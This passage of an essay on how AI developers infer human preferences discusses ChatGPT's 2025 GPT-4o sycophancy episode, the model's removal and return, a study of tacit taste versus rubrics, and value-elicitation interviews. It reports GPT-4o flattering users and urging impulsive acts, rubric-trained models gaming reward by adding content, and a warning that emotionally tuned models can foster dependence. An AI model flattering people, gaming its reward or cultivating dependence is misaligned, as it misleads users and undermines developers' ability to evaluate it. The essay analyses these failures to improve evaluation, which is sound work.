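Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by removing the inconvenience of swapping or letting people try the alternative first. If someone still keeps her mug, they can ask her why, although people are sometimes wrong about why they made a choice. They can also give her the reversal test. If she changes her mind, Bostrom and Ord would take this as evidence that her earlier judgment was biased. If she doesn't, she may cherish the mug or just have a persistent habit.

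Even if Cohen's supporters and critics agreed on what she would choose in every situation, they could still disagree about which choices were mistakes, because they could disagree about whether the existence of a valuable thing gives her a reason to keep it. Nebel argues that her preferences alone cannot show that she is mistaken. She may know all the relevant facts and still prefer the status quo. Calling her preference arbitrary doesn't help either, because this seems to mean that nothing about the options counts in its favour, which is a claim about reasons rather than about what she wants. A designer therefore makes a value judgment that the preference data do not contain, whether they subtract the bonus as an error or keep it.

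This matters most when people have adapted to bad circumstances. Nebel discusses Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who comes to prefer her situation. He holds that her preference is irrational because of what domination is like, not because the preference favours the status quo. A system that learned only from her choices, or from the state of her home, could not distinguish her acceptance of domination from her love of a familiar kitchen.

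A designer may be able to act without settling whether a preference is a bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred wishes conflict with the instructions, the robot could tell Alice and ask her for more information. If the robot asks before it breaks or replaces something, she can explain that the vase was her grandmother's, or that she has been meaning to throw it out for years. The robot would have to choose its questions well, because a person who has to approve every small change, such as a moved cushion, will soon stop reading the requests.

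## ChatGPT's 2025 updates: what ratings and trials did not show

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't ask each one about every product change, so it relies on ratings and trials. This approach went wrong twice for OpenAI in 2025, both times with GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. In April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, then withdrew the update within days. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back after users protested.

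### The April update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" to how the model responded. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

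The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed.

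An invented example shows how a change of weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 points. If it has 50%, the flattering reply leads by 0.10. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that produced both replies equally often, raising the weight from 30% to 50% would reduce candid replies from 73% of the output to 27%.

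### Why the checks looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its own sets of test questions, with generally good results. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and how much people use the model. The company had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence that its answers had improved.

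In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is plausible. Someone who shows the model a poor business plan may enjoy the praise that night and regret it months later, after leaving her job, but the feedback button records only how she felt that night. OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

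The April episode shows more clearly that OpenAI measured the wrong things than that it measured them too briefly. OpenAI recognised the problem two days after completing the release. It later said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, so a longer trial with the same ratings might have looked just as good. The update lasted less than a week, so the episode is not good evidence about months of flattery.

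### How much should a tester's unease count?

Experienced model designers at OpenAI also talk to each new model before its launch. The company calls these sessions "vibe checks" and says they rely partly on judgment and taste. Some testers said the April update felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had done well in OpenAI's other tests, and the company launched it despite these concerns because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

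Releasing the April update was a failure to weigh evidence properly, since the testers' warning had reached the people making the decision. But that failure doesn't explain why the model became flattering. User ratings probably helped teach it to flatter, and similar ratings then helped persuade OpenAI to release it. The testers' warning could have delayed the launch, though the engineers would not have known what to fix from "slightly off".

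How much weight OpenAI should have given its testers' vague warning depends on how often testers are uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw like excessive flattery. Suppose also that trials look good for 90% of sound updates and 70% of flawed ones, because people enjoy flattery, and that testers are uneasy about 20% of sound updates and 60% of flawed ones. If trial results and testers' unease are otherwise independent, a good trial lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 8%, and the testers' unease then raises it to about 21%.

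If releasing a flawed update does ten times as much harm as delaying an update, OpenAI should delay whenever the chance of a flaw is above 10%. In this example, the testers' warning raises the chance above that threshold, so OpenAI should delay. But if testers were uneasy about half of all sound updates, the chance after the same warning would be only about 9%, and OpenAI should release the update. OpenAI describes one warning that proved right but doesn't report how many were false alarms. A company could count them by recording testers' impressions before each launch. These records would be useful for tacit judgments in general, since testers may notice a problem that no written criterion covers.

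After the April update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, test for sycophancy before launches, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. These measures mostly concerned how new models behave, but OpenAI ran into trouble three months later for removing an old one.

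### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in users on August 7, 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quoted the company's announcement that GPT-4o and several other models would disappear at the same time. Once an account had GPT-5, its GPT-4o conversations would continue in the new model, with no transition period. A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* said the change would spare people from picking a model for each task. Only enterprise and education customers could keep the older models, for 60 days.

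The next day, OpenAI staff answered questions on Reddit. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reported that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 it was available to all paying users, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

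Some of the first complaints may have had a technical cause. In a list of updates that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that the system for switching between versions of GPT-5 had broken for part of the launch day, which made the model seem much less capable. But according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he also said that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, traced the return of GPT-4o to a backlash over GPT-5's colder manner. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer on August 15, and in September it postponed the retirement of an older voice mode after hearing that some users found it special.

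In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

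### What the protesters said

Many protesters used the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, analysed 150 posts from August 8 and 9, mostly from X. He and a language model sorted the posts separately, and he decided the cases where the results differed. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones.

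In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between August 6 and 14. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it as a tool, for example in creative work. Some users mourned a particular character they had named. Others had spent a long time learning to get good results from the model and had to start again.

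The largest study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and each could count towards two categories. The last column of the table, which is not from Wu's study, gives an assessment of whether OpenAI could have learned of each reason by asking people to choose between two replies.

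| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason | Would a choice between two replies reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | No |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% | Largely |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | No |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Partly |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% | No |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Only within the person's own long-running conversations |

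These percentages are provisional because Wu had not finished checking the sorting. The checks so far covered 200 posts and used one human reader. The human and the models agreed fairly well on most of the reasons, but less well on the exact combination of reasons in each post.

### What a choice between replies leaves out

Comparing replies can help a company decide which model to make the default, but not whether to remove the other one. Suppose a novelist prefers GPT-5's reply in 60 of 100 comparisons. She may be glad to have the new model and still need GPT-4o to finish a book she has been writing with it for a year. She would give the same answers if she had never used GPT-4o before and did not mind losing it. Coca-Cola's taste tests also did not measure whether people would mind losing the old drink.

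Some users also objected to having no say in the change. Lai found language about rights, such as demands for choice or consent, in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of posts that did not. The share was 52% among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, but there were only 31 such posts. These correlations don't establish that the loss of choice caused the protest, because people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to mention losing a choice. Still, asking people to compare replies would not reveal this objection, however many took part.

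OpenAI could have asked GPT-4o's regular users whether they would rather have both models or only GPT-5. Offering both for a few months and seeing who went back to GPT-4o would have been a better test, since people may misjudge how attached they are. The company ended up running a rough version of this test when it restored GPT-4o and watched how many people used it.

### Were the protesters only a small minority?

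The 0.1% figure suggests that most people adapted, and is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its newer models had improved enough to replace GPT-4o for most users. The protest studies don't provide evidence against this, because they covered only people who had posted about the issue. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, so the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study were equivalent to fewer than one in 100,000 weekly users.

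But the figure probably understates how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say whether it was a share of all users or only of those who could choose the model, and since August only paying users could. If it was a share of all users and one in twenty paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. Wu also notes that from September, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Some people who liked GPT-4o best may have stopped choosing it for that reason.

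Daily use also doesn't measure how much a loss matters to each person. Someone may use GPT-4o only once a month, but for a project she cares about. If a small group strongly wants to keep an old model, that can justify a longer transition without justifying the cost of running the model forever. The evidence supports only the conclusion that some users lost something that mattered to them, and that comparisons of replies would not have shown how much it mattered. It does not show that most users felt this way, or that OpenAI should have kept the model.

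### When attachment may be harmful

The behaviour that OpenAI was trying to reduce could also be part of why people wanted to keep GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described the model as known for its people-pleasing style. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission, shortly before the GPT-5 launch, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief caused by attachment, not as a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

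If a model makes people dependent on it, their loyalty is poor evidence that it is good for them, just as a thumbs-up for flattery is poor evidence of a good answer. A system that learned only from their protests might learn to encourage dependence. But this concern does not apply equally to everyone who protested. A designer who had built her working methods around GPT-4o had a practical reason to object, and an attachment can comfort one person while isolating another. The posts lack the information about people's health and circumstances that researchers would need to tell these cases apart, and attributing the whole protest to status quo bias would not distinguish them either.

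Even if an attachment is harmful, ending it without warning may do further harm. Willison relays this concern from Casey Fiesler, a professor who pointed out that some people already relied on the model for advice about their lives. Naito recommends gradual releases and a short period when both models are available. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. In May 2026, it announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. A transition period gives people time to finish their work or say goodbye, without requiring the company to decide first whose attachment is healthy.

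## Taste in creative and professional work: measuring what stated criteria miss

OpenAI's testers could tell that an update felt off before anyone could say what was wrong with it. Editors, reviewers and comedy writers often judge work this way, and a developer who wants a model to write well has to turn such judgments into a training signal. One common method is to have experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. A language model usually checks an output against each criterion, often with a yes or no, and a program combines the results into one reward, as *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) describes. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models on open-ended writing, the reward is the total score across the criteria divided by the highest possible total.

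A model trained on a rubric can learn only the part of taste that the rubric's criteria express. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much those criteria leave out.

### Judgments that people had already made

The CreativePreferences dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments. It covers 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: mathematics, programming, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Some judgments come from gatekeepers, such as conference organisers, who accept or reject each item. Others come from experts, such as editors filling a news homepage, who select a few items from a large pool, or from crowds who vote, click or cite. Only about 16 million of the judgments are recorded individually. The rest are counted in totals of votes and likes, so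 thousands of judgments may produce a single label for one text.

Spangher and colleagues preferred found judgments, which nobody made for the study, because newcomers learn a field's standards in much the same way, by watching which work gets accepted and rewarded. They also suspect that people who know researchers are watching tend to rely on preferences they can state, though they did not test this. A disadvantage of found judgments is that the text is only one influence on them. On a website, one story may get more votes than another because its author posted it earlier, whereas in an experiment a researcher can show the two side by side.

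### Programs, criteria and a full model

For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the judgments. The first uses only programs, which can check whether a code change breaks existing tests or how a story divides into paragraphs. The second adds criteria stated in words, which a language model applies to each text. For stories, the most useful criteria included contrasts of image and tone, and small tensions that keep people reading. The third, the full model, is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained directly on the texts and the judgments.

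Spangher and colleagues used several automated methods to get the criteria. In one, they showed a language model successful and unsuccessful texts and asked what might distinguish them. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guides and community rules. They then trained a separate model to weigh the selected criteria.

An ideal full model could never do worse than the criteria, because the text already contains all the information in the criteria scores. Real models sometimes do worse because they learn from limited data. Spangher and colleagues trained full models with and without the criteria scores and reported whichever did better on the test data, which slightly favours the full model. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, this choice raises the gap from 0.079 to 0.109.

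These figures are differences in AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen story with many upvotes higher than a randomly chosen story with few. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

On WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt, programs alone reached an AUC of 0.609. Programs and criteria together reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. The verifiability gap is the improvement from adding criteria to programs, here 0.056. The articulability gap is the further improvement from the full model, here 0.127. Since 0.5 is chance, the share of the predictable preference that programs and criteria carry is

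(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

The articulability gap is the other 43%. This split depends on how good the full model is. Another training run, on 76,867 stories, reached 0.802, which would lower the share explained by stated criteria from 57% to 55%. The calculation also leaves out whatever the full model cannot predict, including tastes peculiar to one reader, which the study groups with noise.

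### Where criteria work well

In 19 tasks that Spangher and colleagues examined more closely, the articulability gap averaged 39% of the predictable preference in both peer review and creative writing, and between 11% and 15% in the other five fields. Individual tasks vary more, as the table shows.

| Judgment | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share without the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
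| Upvotes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| BBC articles on the most-read list | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Votes for programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |

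Mathematics and programming are the usual examples of fields where a program can check the answer, but stated criteria leave gaps in both. Programs that checked mathematical correctness barely predicted which answer an asker accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Perhaps most of the answers were correct and askers chose between them for other reasons. The largest gap in programming was 28%, for changes that a project's maintainers accepted, but that figure depends on a model that Spangher and colleagues treat as provisional.

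The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal accounted for most of the predictable preference. Programs accounted for much less, with a median of 30% across the humour tasks. However, the single best criterion for jokes was "virality/shareability", and asking a judge how shareable a joke is comes close to asking whether people will upvote it. Although this criterion is stated in words, applying it still depends on the judge's taste, and a person given the same criterion might not know how to apply it.

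### Crowds, experts and mixed communities

The median gap in AUC was larger for crowd votes (0.047) than for experts choosing a few winners (0.022), and it was 0.044 for gatekeepers. In academic research, programs and criteria accounted for 64% of the predictable preference for papers that a conference picked for prominent presentation, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

Spangher and colleagues connect this to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which is held in a group's shared norms and changes too often to write down. Across tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in each judgment (a rank correlation of 0.46). This correlation mostly reflects the same difference between crowds and experts, so it adds little independent support. Experts may also use criteria that are easier to state because they have to defend their choices.

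A small gap can also mean that nothing predicted the judgment well. On a guest editor's picks for an annual list of the best very short stories, the criteria reached 0.605 and the full model 0.593. This counts as no articulability gap in the study, but the editor may have had plenty of unstated taste that neither predictor learned.

A large gap between the stated criteria and the full model sometimes reflects disagreement between groups. Spangher and colleagues pooled posts from four Reddit forums about books and stories and tried to predict which ones moderators removed. The criteria reached an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. Weighting the criteria separately for each forum raised the AUCs to between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what looked like unstated taste was therefore disagreement about which stated criteria matter. The full model could adjust to each forum because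 a post's text usually shows which forum it belongs to. On eight other tasks, which the researchers divided by genre, topic, subject area or government agency, separate weights did not close the gap.

### Clarity, twists and novelty

To find out what the criteria missed, two annotators read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the criteria rated poorly. In 62% of the texts, they pointed to something in the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist. In 22%, they pointed to something that depended on other texts, usually novelty. These percentages are tentative because the annotators knew which texts the criteria had missed, and one of the study's appendices still describes their results as forthcoming.

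Describing a quality that the criteria missed was not enough to close the gap between the criteria-based predictor and the full model. Oddities and explainers, such as "Aphantasia: A life without mental images", made up 42% of the BBC headlines, but they were less likely than other headlines to reach the most-read list. The criteria-based predictor seems to have rated them lower as a group. They made up 65% of the most-read headlines that it underrated, compared with 12% of similar most-read headlines that both predictors rated well. The full model could apparently pick out some of those that readers would click on. When the researchers turned descriptions like these into extra criteria, the gap shrank by at most 0.025 on any task, and on several tasks it grew.

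Novelty is especially hard for a rubric because it depends on what else people have written. A judge that reads one joke at a time cannot tell whether regular readers have heard it before. When the researchers used it to check whether jokes relied on a move that regular readers would find cheap or overused, it flagged 99% of them. Scoring by the criteria also gave too much credit to papers that merely claimed to be new. The word "novel" appeared in 39% of the rejected abstracts that were overrated and in 28% of similar rejected abstracts that were rated correctly.

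The full model has an advantage because it was trained on many other texts from the same community. To test how much this matters, Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria-based predictor people's judgments of the most similar texts in the training data. For citations, this raised its AUC from 0.627 to 0.746, closing 46% of the gap with the full model. It closed 12% of the gap for stories and did not help for jokes.

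Like variety, novelty is an inseparable value, so a full model can learn it only in part. The model may learn that a certain twist was rare in its training data, but it scores each text separately. If a writing system produces a thousand stories with that twist, the last one scores as highly as the first. The developer would have to tell the model what readers had seen lately, or keep retraining it. When tested on jokes from 2019 and 2020, a model trained on jokes up to 2018 had an AUC 0.042 lower than a model trained on all years, and it was hardly better than the criteria. Having fewer training examples may explain part of the loss. Similar tests on conference papers and BBC headlines showed little decline.

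### Could something else explain the gap?

The researchers may simply have missed some good criteria. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. They also estimated the value of undiscovered criteria with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

remaining gain ≤ gain from the last round × μ / (1 − μ)

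where μ is the share of criteria proposed in the last round that nobody had proposed before. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.010 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most about 0.007. This assumes that the most useful criteria tend to turn up first. The bound does not rule out missing criteria everywhere. For papers picked for prominent presentation, it was 0.086 and the gap was only 0.050. No expert wrote a rubric for the study either, and a good one might include something that the automated search never proposed.

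A weak judge could also create a gap by applying good criteria badly. Rewriting the instructions for each judge raised the AUC by at most 0.05, and the researchers estimated that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. On stories, even the best combination of judge and instructions scored 0.14 below the full model.

Spurious cues are a more serious problem. Posting time alone predicted story upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model. The full model is not given the posting time, but a story's style or length may correlate with it. Controlling for posting time reduced one estimate of the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing only stories posted at similar points in the sequence of replies reduced it by about 30%.

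They also listed 70 suspect features of the stories, such as very short paragraphs, and removed whatever part of the full model's score these could predict. Its AUC fell to 0.737, still well above the criteria's. But when they did the same for 13 tasks, the full model stayed above the criteria on only three, and on one of those by just 0.005. Spangher and colleagues call the other ten results uninformative because the procedure also removes real quality that correlates with a suspect feature, since a longer story, for example, may also be a better one. This is a fair defence, but the evidence for a real gap is still much stronger for stories and citations than for most other tasks.

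Words can also convey more than a list of criteria does. The researchers had a language model describe each story in 60 words, without seeing the votes or the criteria, and trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. It reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories, so the descriptions kept 77% of the full stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, plot summaries with no evaluative language did almost as well. Much of what readers responded to was therefore easy to report in words, but the criteria lacked the rule that connects a story's content to its votes.

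Spangher and colleagues define the gap by what the criteria fail to predict. They rule out other explanations to argue that the gap may reflect tacit knowledge, but they do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. They trained only one full model per task, so chance differences between training runs could affect the smaller gaps.

### Choosing the best text

A difference in AUC doesn't show how often two predictors would choose different texts. Spangher and colleagues therefore took groups of items in which people had favoured some over others, such as the answers to one question, and had each predictor pick its top item from every group. The table shows how many more successful picks the full model made per 100 groups. For cases where the two predictors disagreed, the last column compares how often each picked the item people chose.

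| Task | Extra successful picks per 100 groups | Odds in favour of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 17.1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Conference acceptance | 10.9 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 6.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers picked for prominent presentation | 6.5 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Upvotes for stories | 6.1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The full model did better on 13 of 16 tasks. Odds of 1.5 to 1 for stories mean that when exactly one of the two picks was right, it was the one based on the criteria 40% of the time. A small gap in AUC did not guarantee that picks based on the criteria would be good. The gap was smaller for accepted mathematics answers than for votes on mathematics answers, but the full model's advantage in picking was larger, at about 7 extra successes per 100 groups for accepted answers and 1 for votes. When the candidates are close in quality, a slightly worse predictor can often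 pick the wrong one.

The researchers then had both predictors rank pools of texts that included 18 generated by language models. The full model's top text ranked above about 70% of the pool according to the criteria, while the criteria's top text ranked above only about 60% according to the full model. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top text was a scene between a master and an apprentice with plenty of dialogue, escalation and payoff. The full model's top text was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top text about tenth out of 22.

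Spangher and colleagues compare this asymmetry to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Selecting texts by the stated criteria seems to lose some unstated preferences, while selecting by the full model keeps more of the stated ones. But nobody judged the generated texts, so the rankings show only how much the predictors disagree. An asymmetry is also unsurprising when one predictor has learned much of what the other measures.

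### Training on rubrics and constitutions

Picking the best of about 20 texts also applies much weaker optimisation pressure than training does. Spangher and colleagues did not train a system against either predictor, so they have not shown that rubrics make a model's writing worse. There is still reason to expect this, because optimisers tend to sacrifice whatever their goal leaves out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for a simple model.

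*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward an answer for containing something. Training raised the share of these items that answers satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for items about what to avoid or get right fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A model can therefore earn reward by adding material without improving its answers much. Such rubrics are poorly suited to measuring taste, which often means knowing what to leave out, such as an overused idiom.

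A rubric may also stop helping just when taste begins to matter. If two stories satisfy all ten items on a list, they get the same reward, even if any editor would prefer one of them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that any fixed list has this limit, however well it is designed. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, add that good creative work can be valuable in ways the rubric's writers did not anticipate.

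Constitution-based training has a related weakness. A constitution is a set of written principles that a language model uses to judge answers, and those judgments help train another model. Unlike a yes-or-no checklist, a constitution lets the judge consider an answer as a whole and apply taste it learned in training. Whether that helps seems to depend on the task. When Spangher and colleagues asked their judge to predict the outcome without any criteria, it scored 0.835 for citations, far above the score for the criteria, though it may have memorized some famous papers. For stories it scored only 0.607, below the criteria. They did not test a constitution itself, but the result for stories suggests that a judge's own taste would not reliably capture what written criteria miss.

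Training on the full model's scores instead would capture more of what readers reward, including things they might not endorse. Upvotes can reflect timing or familiarity, and citations measure attention as well as merit. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, which also came from people's ordinary activity, probably helped teach GPT-4o to flatter. A developer can read a list of criteria and remove one that rewards the wrong thing, but it is much harder to find and remove a preference encoded in a network's weights.

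Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring how much stated criteria miss before choosing a method. Rubrics and written instructions will probably be enough if the criteria miss little. For larger gaps, they suggest learning from a field's actual decisions, or leaving the final choice to people if the model cannot learn enough. A magazine, for example, could use criteria to screen out stories with obvious faults and have an editor choose among the rest. It would also have to check some of the rejected stories, because a strict screen might discard the unusual ones the editor would have liked most.

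## Putting unstated values into words: interviews and the analysis of preference data

An editor who can't write down her standards may still be able to describe one choice she made and what she was paying attention to at the time. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) based an interview method called moral graph elicitation on this idea and tried it with 500 Americans. Other researchers start with choices people have already made and infer the reasons from them.

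### An interview about what people attend to

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. A woman picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something she cherishes. The method records such criteria on a "values card", which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things the person attends to. The card is more exact than a word like "honesty", since one honest person attends to the limits of her evidence and another to ways that people could misread her.

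Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If she answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time she had lived by the value, or about someone she admired for living by it. It then wrote a card, which she could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

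The second stage compares values. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other one, or balance it against something else. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. In one story, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that they had always been aiming for a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better route to it. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They drew no arrow between sparking curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, because neither clarifies the other.

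The arrows make up the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. PageRank gives a value more credit for beating values that have themselves beaten others.

### What the trial measured

Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes. All the participants together produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, which formed only one small cycle. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and about 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position.

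These figures show that people liked the process. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph or test whether a card predicts its owner's later choices. Approval of a card is weak evidence of its accuracy, because people can be mistaken about what influenced them, as the readers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were.

The one full transcript in the paper shows that an interview can uncover a relevant experience and still lose a condition the person places on their value. A woman began by calling abortion murder. Under questioning, she recalled a time in college when she had thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own.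 The chatbot told her that the card concerned only its conversations with her, although the study was collecting values to guide a model's replies to everyone. Her final reply was "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and left the card as it was, although she had stated her condition three times and had been given a chance to edit the card.

Another weak point is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by also writing a story for the opposite change and seeing whether participants reject it.

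When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time and cards written for their own 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but it could also mean that many cards are vague enough to suit almost any question.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a general research programme in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They want "thick models of value", which have enough structure to separate values from other influences on choice, represent shared norms, and carry over to new situations. A preference ordering can't do this because it treats a choice made out of addiction like one made out of conviction. Plain text can leave too much open. For example, an instruction to be helpful does not settle whether a chatbot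 should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. A thick model might accept something as a value only if people consider it part of living well, it comes from real practices, it remains good from many points of view, or it improves on an earlier value.

The proposal adds little evidence that interviews work. Its main case study is the 2024 trial, whose three authors all worked on the proposal too. The proposal also describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

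It also has particular trouble with variety. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. By this standard, a woman who thinks a good life should include surprises holds a value, while a woman who is just tired of lasagne probably has only a taste. A good dinner service would vary the menu for both. An interviewer who keeps only what people regard as part of living well may discard the second woman's wish before anyone has considered how much it matters.

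### Questions that predict answers

An earlier experiment tested interviews by how well they predicted people's answers instead of by their approval. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then estimated how they would answer new cases. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three tasks, such as saying which online articles they would like to read or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled ready-made examples.

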